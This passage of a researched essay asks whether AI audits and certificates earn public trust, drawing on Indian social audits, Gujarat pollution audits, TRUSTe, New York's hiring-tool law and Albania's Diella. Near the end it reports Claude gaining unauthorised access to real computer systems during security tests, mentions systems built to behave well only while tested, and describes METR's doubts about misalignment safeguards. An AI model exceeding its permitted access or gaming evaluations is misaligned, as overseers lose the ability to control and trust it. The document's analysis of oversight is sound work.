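People who trusted the government trusted DeepSeek, the domestic product, clearly more than ChatGPT. This gap almost disappeared among people who distrusted the government. They also rated ChatGPT lower than the first group did. If certificates work the same way, people who distrust their government would find a foreign mark about as believable as a domestic one, and neither very believable.

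That is a large assumption, because the study was about who made the AI rather than who checked it. China also restricts access to ChatGPT, so people who use it there are unusual. Some participants may simply have rated everything highly.

The foreign body's role also matters. Suppose a borrower thinks a foreign laboratory is honest with probability 0.9 and her own ministry with probability 0.3. With the same invented pass rates for good and bad tools as before, a pass that the laboratory publishes itself raises her belief that a credit tool is good from 0.50 to 0.76. If the ministry instead decides which documents the laboratory sees and issues the final certificate, either of them could let a bad tool through, so she has to believe that both are honest. If their honesty is independent, the probability of that is 0.27, and a pass raises her belief only to 0.55, so the ministry gains almost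 nothing by paying for a foreign laboratory. A local certifier that applies an international standard, as SanCert does in South Africa, gains even less credibility from abroad, because people who distrust local inspectors rarely object to the wording of the standard.

One objection to foreign certifiers, apart from whether people believe them, is that nobody in Lima elected the officials in Brussels. Most of the publics that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed do not seem to mind international rules as such. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred them to national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and only Chinese respondents preferred national rules. But few Brazilians trust the EU on AI, so those who want international rules may not want European ones. They might be more willing to accept rules from a body in which Brazil had a vote.

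Foreign certifiers may also miss local harms. A laboratory in Munich could test a lending chatbot thoroughly in Spanish and never find out that the chatbot misunderstands customers whose first language is Quechua, or that a Peruvian surname can reveal a borrower's ethnicity. Hiring Peruvians would solve this problem fairly cheaply, but the laboratory has to know that it needs them.

A foreign certifier's lack of power to punish is harder to fix. It can withdraw its mark, but it can't fine a Peruvian bank, seize its records or make it compensate anyone. If Knowles and Richards are right that people come to trust AI by seeing an authority punish the makers of bad systems, a foreign mark lacks the most important source of that trust. A bank with branches only in Peru has nothing to lose in Europe, unlike a company that also sells its software there.

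### Checking by the people affected

In India, people who depend on a public programme have helped to audit it. A 2005 Act promised at least 100 days of paid work a year to every rural household that asked for it. Officials could steal from the scheme by billing for non-existent workers or undelivered materials, so the Act required village assemblies to carry out "social audits". The idea came from a workers' and peasants' organisation in Rajasthan, the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, which held public hearings on village works in the 1990s. Andhra Pradesh took the idea furthest. *Spectators or participants* (Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta, 2019) counts six rounds of audits there, covering more than 21,000 village councils. India has since repealed the Act, but its replacement keeps social audits, according to BehanBox's *Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA* by Sowmya Kidambi,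 who ran the Andhra Pradesh audit unit.

Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, describe how an audit worked in Andhra Pradesh:

1. The audit team demanded the scheme's records from the subdistrict office under India's right-to-information law.
2. State and district auditors recruited local people who worked on the scheme and trained them for two days.
3. For about a week, the team went from door to door in every village, asking the people in the attendance registers whether they had done the work and received the pay on record. It also inspected worksites and wrote down complaints.
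4. At a public hearing, which the officials in charge had to attend, the team read out the complaints, witnesses confirmed them, and the accused officials could defend themselves.
5. The officer who chaired the hearing recorded who was responsible for each confirmed irregularity.

A woman who has never read an audit report can take part in this, because she knows whether she spent ten days digging a pond. The audits were also cheap, costing 0.5% to 1% of the scheme's spending.

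The audits were good at finding theft but did little to stop it. Afridi and Iversen followed 300 village councils through up to three rounds of audits between 2006 and 2010. Repeated audits did not reduce the total number of irregularities, although the average sum involved in a wage irregularity fell somewhat. Irregularities over materials increased. The first round found about 0.4 per audit, and the third found about 1.3 more after statistical adjustments. Much of the increase came from bribes and missing records. Villagers can tell when their wages are short, but few know how much cement a contractor was supposed to deliver, so officials seem to have moved their stealing to materials, where villagers were less likely to notice it.

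The study compares later audits with the first one rather than audited villages with unaudited ones, so it can't show what the first audit achieved. The number of recorded irregularities also depends on how hard the auditors look. Afridi and Iversen adjusted for changes over time and got similar results when they used only the complaints the audit team had filed, which makes better detection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

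Lack of punishment probably explains much of the disappointment. In the study's eight districts, audits up to 2013 found someone responsible for 107,387 irregularities. Fewer than 1% led to dismissal or criminal action, and the state had yet to recover 87% of the missing money.

Kidambi is more positive, calling the audits a strong deterrent in Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and several other states. In 2022, the central government sent more than 20 inspection teams to Telangana, often with a day's notice, and they found few problems that the social audits had not already reported. These inspections came in a later period, so the audits may have improved by then. But the inspections are better evidence that the audits found theft than that they prevented it, and Kidambi built the institution being judged. Weak follow-up was a serious flaw in both accounts.

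There is less evidence about trust. Development Pathways' *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection India Case Study* (2018) cites a survey of 206 workers, of whom 92% called the audits an effective way of interacting with officials and 85% said the audits had made them more confident about asking officials for information. Self-confidence is different from trust in officials, and a worker may ask more questions because she has heard how much they stole. Of the 151 workers who had a complaint, 125 raised it during the audit, but only 22 spoke at the village meeting and 14 at the subdistrict hearing. All those who spoke said they could do so freely, but anyone who was afraid had presumably kept quiet.

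The audits did make people aware of the scheme. In a World Bank survey of 840 labourers that Development Pathways also cites, 39% had heard of it before the audit and 98% afterwards. Very few people know of any rules on AI in their country. A week of door-to-door visits might change that, but a logo on a bank's website is unlikely to.

Local people are not automatically independent, however. The government of Andhra Pradesh mostly kept established non-profits out of the audits because it feared that they were part of the local corruption, so non-profits may not be as popular everywhere as they were in the British experiment. Auditors also need protection. Kidambi recalls that a minister's brother had one of them abducted in the middle of an audit. Audit units in many states have depended for money and staff on the governments they audit. In 2025–26, audits in Tamil Nadu recorded 337,773 cases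 of financial misappropriation, while audits in Gujarat recorded 93. Differences in the scheme's size can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and Kidambi attributes the low figures in Gujarat and several other states to audits that political interference compromised or that never took place.

### What would carry over to AI

The Indian audits worked best on facts that the workers knew themselves. In the first round, workers on the scheme filed 80% of the complaints about wages, while the audit teams filed 80% of those about materials. Audits of AI would need a similar division of labour. A borrower can say whether a bank's credit tool has her income right, whether it has confused her with her sister-in-law and whether anyone explained the refusal. But someone has to collect and analyse thousands of decisions to find out whether the tool turns down people from her district more often than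 equally reliable borrowers elsewhere.

The closest match is a government program that decides who gets benefits, such as the Dutch tax authorities' search for childcare fraud. A parent under suspicion knows whether her child went to nursery on the days she claimed for, and if a hundred parents in one hall tell the same story, the pattern is easy to see. The agency has a file on each of them, and the law could require its managers to attend. Hiring software is a much worse match because rejected applicants live all over the country, do not know one another, and often do not know that software was involved.

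Reading the records aloud would also expose private information. Attendance registers for a village pond are not very private, but few people want their neighbours to hear about their debts or medical history. Auditors could remove the names, but then the neighbours could no longer point out that a person in the records died three years ago.

Getting the records could be even harder. Indian auditors had a legal right to them, but officials still hid files or kept the auditors waiting until the state threatened to suspend anyone who did not hand them over within 48 hours. A private lender usually has no such duty and would probably call its model a trade secret. Without a law that opened the records, angry customers could come to a hearing about a lending app, but the lender would not be there to answer them.

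If a hearing did take place, people could watch the checking and know some of the people who do it, which AI certification gives them almost no chance to do. Many of the auditors in Andhra Pradesh came from families that worked on the scheme. That kind of trust is personal and does not spread far. A borrower 500 kilometres away, who was not in the hall to see the bank's manager answer questions, gets a report about it and has to decide whether to believe the people who wrote it.

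## Whether certificates track the quality of what they certify

A certificate deserves trust only if certified systems are better than uncertified ones. They may not be, even without forgery. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and the companies most eager for a certificate may be those with the most to hide. An auditor may read documents instead of testing what a system does, and the company may change the system soon after the audit. These problems are older than AI, and two of the most useful studies of them concern Indian factories and American websites.

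### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the rules are strict. Audit teams need degrees in relevant sciences and must renew their certification every two years. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

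Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that many audit reports were fabricated. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently didn't take all the samples.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of their particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose that range, because the factory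 would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

The researchers then worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half the factories, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. The others got a package of changes:

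1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

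False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The following rough estimates assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. Under the old system, about 66% of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit really were, not much better than the 56% for all readings. Under the new system, it was about 92%, compared with 62% for all readings. In terms of the earlier model of the borrower and the auditor, a pass multiplied the odds of a clean reading by about 1.5 before the reform and by about 7 after it.

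Some auditors still invented numbers under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the factories with the new system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. But the share of readings within the legal limits was 57% in the factories that chose their own auditors and under 3 points higher in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

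The regulator's habits explain this combination. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it usually threatened to close the factory or cut off its power. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Honest audits therefore led the worst polluters to cut their pollution, though many stayed above the limit, but gave factories slightly over it little reason to act. A certificate that recorded only pass or fail would not have shown most of the improvement.

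### What made the auditors more honest

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, but they do have some weaker evidence. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began. Near the end of the experiment, auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate in factories outside the new system, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

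Higher pay alone probably did little to make audit firms report honestly. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the factory had not hired it. If firms had reported honestly just because they were better off, they would have done so everywhere.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, because factories would seek them out. If the fixed fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an honest auditor would have to skip some of it.

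Gujarat's regulator had poor information, and its staff hardly read the audit reports because they considered them useless. But it could punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it had ordered power or water cut off at about a tenth of those that later took part. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund and assigned the auditors themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a regulator with real powers and bad information can get much more honest audits if someone else assigns the auditors at random. It doesn't show what happens if the person assigning them has political connections. It also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started taking bribes in a third.

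In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Existing AI schemes mostly work the same way. A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification picks its certifier, and under the Illinois law a developer will hire its own auditor, though the law restricts financial conflicts of interest. For credit tools, a regulator could copy Gujarat's approach fairly closely. Banks would pay into a fund, the regulator would choose auditors at random, and a university would repeat one in five tests.

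Repeating a test on a stored copy of a model should be cheaper than sending engineers to a factory. Deciding what counts as a wrong answer is harder. Gujarat law limits smoke to 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but there is no equally settled number for how fair a credit tool must be.

### Why bad companies want good marks

Random assignment would not fix a voluntary scheme if mostly bad companies volunteered. Economists call this problem adverse selection, where the people or firms who take up an offer are worse than average because they have the most to gain.

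In a hypothetical market of 1,000 online shops, 900 are honest and 100 cheat their customers. Many honest shops have loyal customers and so have little need for a trust seal, and only 10% of honest shops apply for one. Cheating shops can't rely on loyal customers, so 40% of them apply. The certifier is honest but not very thorough. It passes every honest applicant and catches 40% of the cheating ones.

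| | Honest shops | Cheats | Share who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shops | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Applied for the seal | 90 | 40 | 31% |
| Got the seal | 90 | 24 | 21% |
| Have no seal | 810 | 76 | 9% |

A customer who sees the seal should be more worried than one who doesn't, although the certifier took no bribes and turned away nobody but cheats. The earlier model left this out because it assumed that every tool went through an audit. If companies decide for themselves whether to apply, a pass multiplies the odds that a company is good by

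(share of good companies that apply × a) / (share of bad companies that apply × b)

where a and b are the auditor's pass rates for good and bad applicants. Here the result is (0.1 × 1) / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.42, so the seal cuts the odds by more than half. Because cheats are four times as likely to apply, the certifier would have to catch more than three-quarters of them before its seal became good news.

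In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School checked more than 500,000 popular websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he accounted for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. His *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* attributes the difference to lax checking, and finds that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

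TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every site that passed had to change its policies, practices or pages first. The failure rate is a poor defence, because the imaginary certifier above also rejects 12% of its applicants (16 out of 130) and its seal still marks the worse shops.

The changes TRUSTe required of sites are a better argument in its defense. A bad site might have improved because of TRUSTe and still have been worse than the average site that never applied. Edelman's comparison would miss that improvement because he compared sites with each other rather than with their own past. TRUSTe's standards also covered privacy, which is only one part of site safety. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, by SiteAdvisor's ratings, visitors were wrong to take the seal as a sign that a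 site was safer than others.

Voluntary AI certificates could also attract worse companies more than good ones. A famous software company can sell a hiring tool on its name, while an unknown one needs something to show the purchasing department. But an audit costs money and takes effort, which may put off the worst companies, and if enough large customers insist on a certificate, good companies have to apply too. A law that requires every company to take part should remove the problem if they all comply.

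### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 has complied with the audit requirement once it publishes the figure, although it may still face a discrimination case under other laws.

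*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for disclosures under New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing audit result therefore has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, and a job applicant can't tell that employer from one that reads every CV by hand.

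Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 published audits that they could find up to early November 2024. About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some of these, the auditor had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats anyone.

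Real records can also mislead, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. One employer might advance the top half of candidates and another only the top tenth, with very different effects on who gets an interview. An employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, and readers usually can't tell.

Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 45% of men and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for an impact ratio of 0.89. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 40 out of 150 and the ratio drops to 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could fall below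 0.8. That case is unlikely, and when they assumed that people with missing data resembled the other applicants, 28% of the ratios fell below 0.8.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules leave open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they should interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision, including the recruiter who reads its rankings. Audits are required to compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects everyone over 50 could have perfect ratios.

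A yearly audit can also go out of date within weeks. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report for 13 employers or vendors, but the reports had no version numbers or other details to show whether the tool had changed. A ratio may improve from one year to the next because the maker fixed the tool or because different people applied.

New York also had an agency to enforce the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted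 the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints from the public, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

These 17 potential problems were failures to follow the law's rules. They don't show that the tools discriminate, but they show that the department's approval was weak evidence of compliance. They came to light because an office independent of the department had the power to check its work and publish the result. In many low-trust societies, people would doubt such an office first.

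### Fake paperwork

Auditors who rely on documents are also easier to deceive than auditors who run tests. Delve, a San Francisco start-up, sells software that helps companies get security certificates such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management much as ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that a 2026 post accused Delve of misleading hundreds of clients and fabricating "evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened." Delve did not respond to Inc.'s request for comment. In a statement on 4 April, it attributed its earlier silence to ongoing investigations, according to coverage reposted by Infinity Compliance. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, parted ways with it.

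The allegations against Delve are unproven, but the method the post described would work. A certifier that assesses a management system asks for minutes, policies and test records, and a language model can write convincing minutes of a meeting that never took place. Faking a test of behaviour is harder, though not impossible, because the company would have to build a system that behaves well while someone is testing it.

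Delve promised certification in days instead of weeks or months, and many customers chose it for that reason. A start-up often needs the certificate to win a contract with a large company or a government. If the buyer checks only whether the certificate exists, the start-up has no commercial reason to pay more for a stricter audit.

### A reviewer that disagreed in public

An outside reviewer can also publish its reasoning instead of issuing a pass. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued a *Risk Report* (2026) covering several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, then let METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, review that part of the report.

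In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but not with much of its argument. They thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

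METR and Anthropic would have given the same result on a pass-or-fail certificate. The certificate would have left out METR's point that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which matters because a stronger model might not be safe.

The terms of the review were not ideal for independence, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or blacked out any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that they changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. However, the public might never hear of a critical review that a company vetoed, so published reviews can't show how often that happens. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could find flaws in the argument but couldn't check its factual claims.

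METR got much more access for its next review and disagreed again. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, considers how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended stock-market filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on models it expected to build rather than those it had.

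METR's greater access did not give readers more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive, but they have to take METR's word for the rest. This is an instance of Shapiro's problem of who guards the guardians, though METR is open about it.

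Preparing for an outside review can also turn up things that a company has missed, even before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August found transcripts that they had missed in that search. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

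METR's approach is not a replacement for certification. Its reviews are long and technical, and someone deciding whether to use a bank's chatbot will not read them. They also cover only one company, which agreed to let METR in. But a reviewer that sometimes publicly disagrees with its client gives people a reason to believe it when it agrees, much as a fail in the earlier model convinced both borrowers that the auditor was honest.

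### Worse audits or less belief in them

People in a low-trust society may be right to doubt AI certificates, because local auditors may pass more bad systems than auditors elsewhere. Or the audits may be just as good, and people may doubt them only because they doubt everything official. If the audits are worse, the government should fix them before advertising them, but if they are already good, it needs to find a way to show that.

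Opinion surveys cannot separate the quality of certificates from people's belief in them. Researchers would have to measure quality by repeating a random sample of audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but in several countries. They would also have to measure belief by showing people the same audit result with different certifiers' names on it. If repeat tests found that 5% of certified credit tools in both Peru and Denmark should have failed, but Peruvians gave the certificate much less weight, the problem would be belief. If the figure was 30% in Peru and 5% in Denmark, Peruvians would have good reason to give the certificate less weight.

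The cases above show at least that bad audits occur in very different places. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, so the people who knew the system best distrusted it with good reason. Yet India is one of the countries where people report the most confidence in their government's handling of AI, which suggests that general confidence is a poor guide to the quality of any particular audit. The TRUSTe and Local Law 144 cases are American, and Duflo and colleagues also cite research on two American credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

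This doesn't prove that audits are equally good everywhere, because researchers tend to study audits that have gone wrong, and none of these studies compares countries. Audits are probably worse where courts and regulators are weak, because an auditor who lies has less to fear, an employee who reports him has less protection, and whoever repeats his tests may take bribes as well.

The same Gujarati audit firms, working in the same cities and the same months, reported more truthfully at some factories than at others. The difference was in who had chosen them, who paid them and who might check their work. This is the best evidence that poor auditing is not a fixed national trait. It also matters for attempts to borrow credibility from abroad, because a European certifier that a Peruvian bank selects and pays has some of the same temptations as a Peruvian one, although it may have more of a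 reputation to lose.

Where a standard sets a numerical pass mark, anyone can look for bad audits in many countries at once, and more cheaply than by repeating tests, by checking whether published results cluster just inside the limit. Auditors who invent results tend to put them there, as they did with Gujarat's boiler smoke. A cluster isn't proof, because factories might aim for the limit to save money, but it shows where to send engineers. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such pass mark. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the published audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors there were evidently not adjusting every result to satisfy the four-fifths rule. They had less reason to, since the law sets no pass mark.

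## How distrust of institutions can raise trust in AI

Some people may favour an unaudited, uncertified AI system because they trust the officials it would replace even less. This substitution pathway differs from the stewardship pathway, in which people favour AI because they trust institutions to govern it.

### From a corrupt official to an honest machine

Suppose a builder bids for a contract to repair a school, and has already lost three such contracts to a company owned by the mayor's cousin. She might reason as follows:

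1. The officials who compare the bids will probably favour someone, for money, family or party.
2. A computer program has no use for money and no cousins.
3. Checking documents and comparing prices are tasks that a program can do.
4. She would therefore rather have a program choose the winner.

A person may prefer an AI program to officials she distrusts without trusting the program much. If she gives the officials a 20% chance of treating her fairly and the program 40%, she should choose the program, although she still expects unfair treatment. A survey that asked only which she preferred would count her as a supporter of AI.

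Her distrust also has to outweigh a common preference for people over machines. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, in *Let the Machine Decide*, write that consumers tend to trust humans more than machines and often assume algorithms are less effective at tasks that seem subjective. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people thought less of an assessment attributed to an algorithm than of an identical one attributed to a human.

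Whether people prefer AI or a human to make a decision may depend on whether they are thinking about human bias. In experiments about allocating scarce resources, participants thought AI more capable of being impartial than humans, but still preferred a human to decide. They switched to AI when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. People get similar reminders where the news regularly reports rigged tenders.

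### Evidence from Colombia and a global survey

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, tested a similar idea on 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university. The students first rated how much they trusted AI, voice assistants, priests, adults and people their own age. They then chose one of the five as a guide for each of 30 questions, such as how to find the year the light bulb was invented or what to do about a wish for revenge.

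In a study by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. AI did best on factual questions, and in one group of nine it got 74% of the choices. For three questions on which students favoured AI, the researchers trained statistical models to predict who would choose it. In these models, students who had less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. The researchers call this "deferred trust", in which people who distrust other people rely on AI instead. They connect it to work by Molina and Sundar on the "positive machine heuristic", a mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective.

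However, the models predicted the choices poorly. Given one student who had chosen AI and one who had not, they would have identified the first between 54% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another measure, average precision, is high whenever most people make the same choice, so random guessing scores about 0.74 where 74% of choices go to AI. The researchers call the models' performance strong because it reached 0.88 on this measure.

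The design could also produce this result without any increase in students' trust in AI. Students had to choose one of the five guides, so a student who ruled out priests and adults had only three left and was more likely to choose AI. A better test would let people reject all the guides, or would remind some people of a human's failings and then ask everyone how much they trust AI.

The study is also a poor guide to how citizens see the state. The 55 students were about 19 years old on average, and 45 were women. They rated people rather than courts or ministries, and a student who distrusts priests can still trust the tax office.

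The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys about 1,000 people from around the world in each round of its Global Dialogues. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that in three rounds between March and August 2025, respondents consistently thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and slightly more people agreed each time. Respondents also trusted chatbots more than faith or community leaders to act in their best interests. They trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than chatbots.

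These results fit the substitution pathway but do not show that distrust of politicians caused the trust in chatbots. People may rate chatbots highly because they get useful answers from them, and would do so even under an excellent government. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to check, within each country, whether the respondents who thought worst of their representatives were also the keenest on AI. They may not find this, because within the World Values Survey's profile of distrustful people who like AI, the more distrustful people were less keen on it.

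The survey also covered chatbots, which most users choose for themselves and can stop using. A government system that awards contracts or benefits is different because the politicians people distrust may install it.

### Albania's AI minister

The substitution pathway became a government programme in Albania in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet, responsible for overseeing all public procurement. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

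Albanians had reason to want a change. Brojka's *AI in public Procurement* (2026) cites figures of 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases, and notes that Albania ranks 91st of 182 on Transparency International's corruption index. In October 2025, prosecutors indicted the deputy prime minister for allegedly manipulating procurement for a €190 million tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025).

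When Rama made his promise, Diella was a chatbot. The state's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). It helped people through official procedures on the government's online platform and produced electronically authenticated documents (Prime9ja, 2025), but this work did not include deciding who won contracts.

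More than a year later, the procurement system still did not exist. On 17 November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building it, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble a virtual file on every business from more than 40 public registries, so that bidders no longer have to collect paperwork. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of budget limits and the evaluation of bids. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon.

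Two other accounts describe a more advanced project, which is hard to reconcile with the government being only about to start building the system in November 2026. In an undated speech on the Albanian Council of Ministers' website, Rama said that moving procurement to AI was at an "advanced stage" and that much of the work no longer needed people. Koha, a news outlet, cites a December analysis in which experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial.

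The government has also given different answers about how much Diella will decide. On 10 November 2026, 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reported that Rama aimed to have AI run procurement entirely. A week later, when his government announced the new model, it said humans would still make the decisions. His earlier speech had also left the final decision to the "competent commission", which would use information from Diella, making Diella an adviser despite its title of minister.

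### The agency behind Diella

Koha reports that AKSHI controls many of the state's online systems, including Diella. The opinion newsletter thealbanianmechanism says in *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* that the agency is directly under the prime minister's office. If that is right, the government that awards the contracts also controlled the agency that ran the system meant to prevent corrupt contracts.

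In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors took measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, whom they placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). By August 2026, both faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. The allegations are unproven, and nobody had been indicted at that point. Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group, Tirana Times (2026) reported.

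The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders under suspicion, so the case does not show that anyone corrupted the program. But even an uncorrupted program may not be enough, because criminals who cannot intimidate Diella can still intimidate the companies that deal with it. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against AKSHI tenders. In such a case, a procurement program would record only that the company had withdrawn its appeal.

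The government has since reorganised the work. At a press conference published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, Rama announced a new company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to work alongside AKSHI and recruit specialists for the project. A central purchasing body now runs tenders instead of the ministries. These changes take procurement away from individual ministers, but the state owns the new company. Rama has not changed his pitch. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

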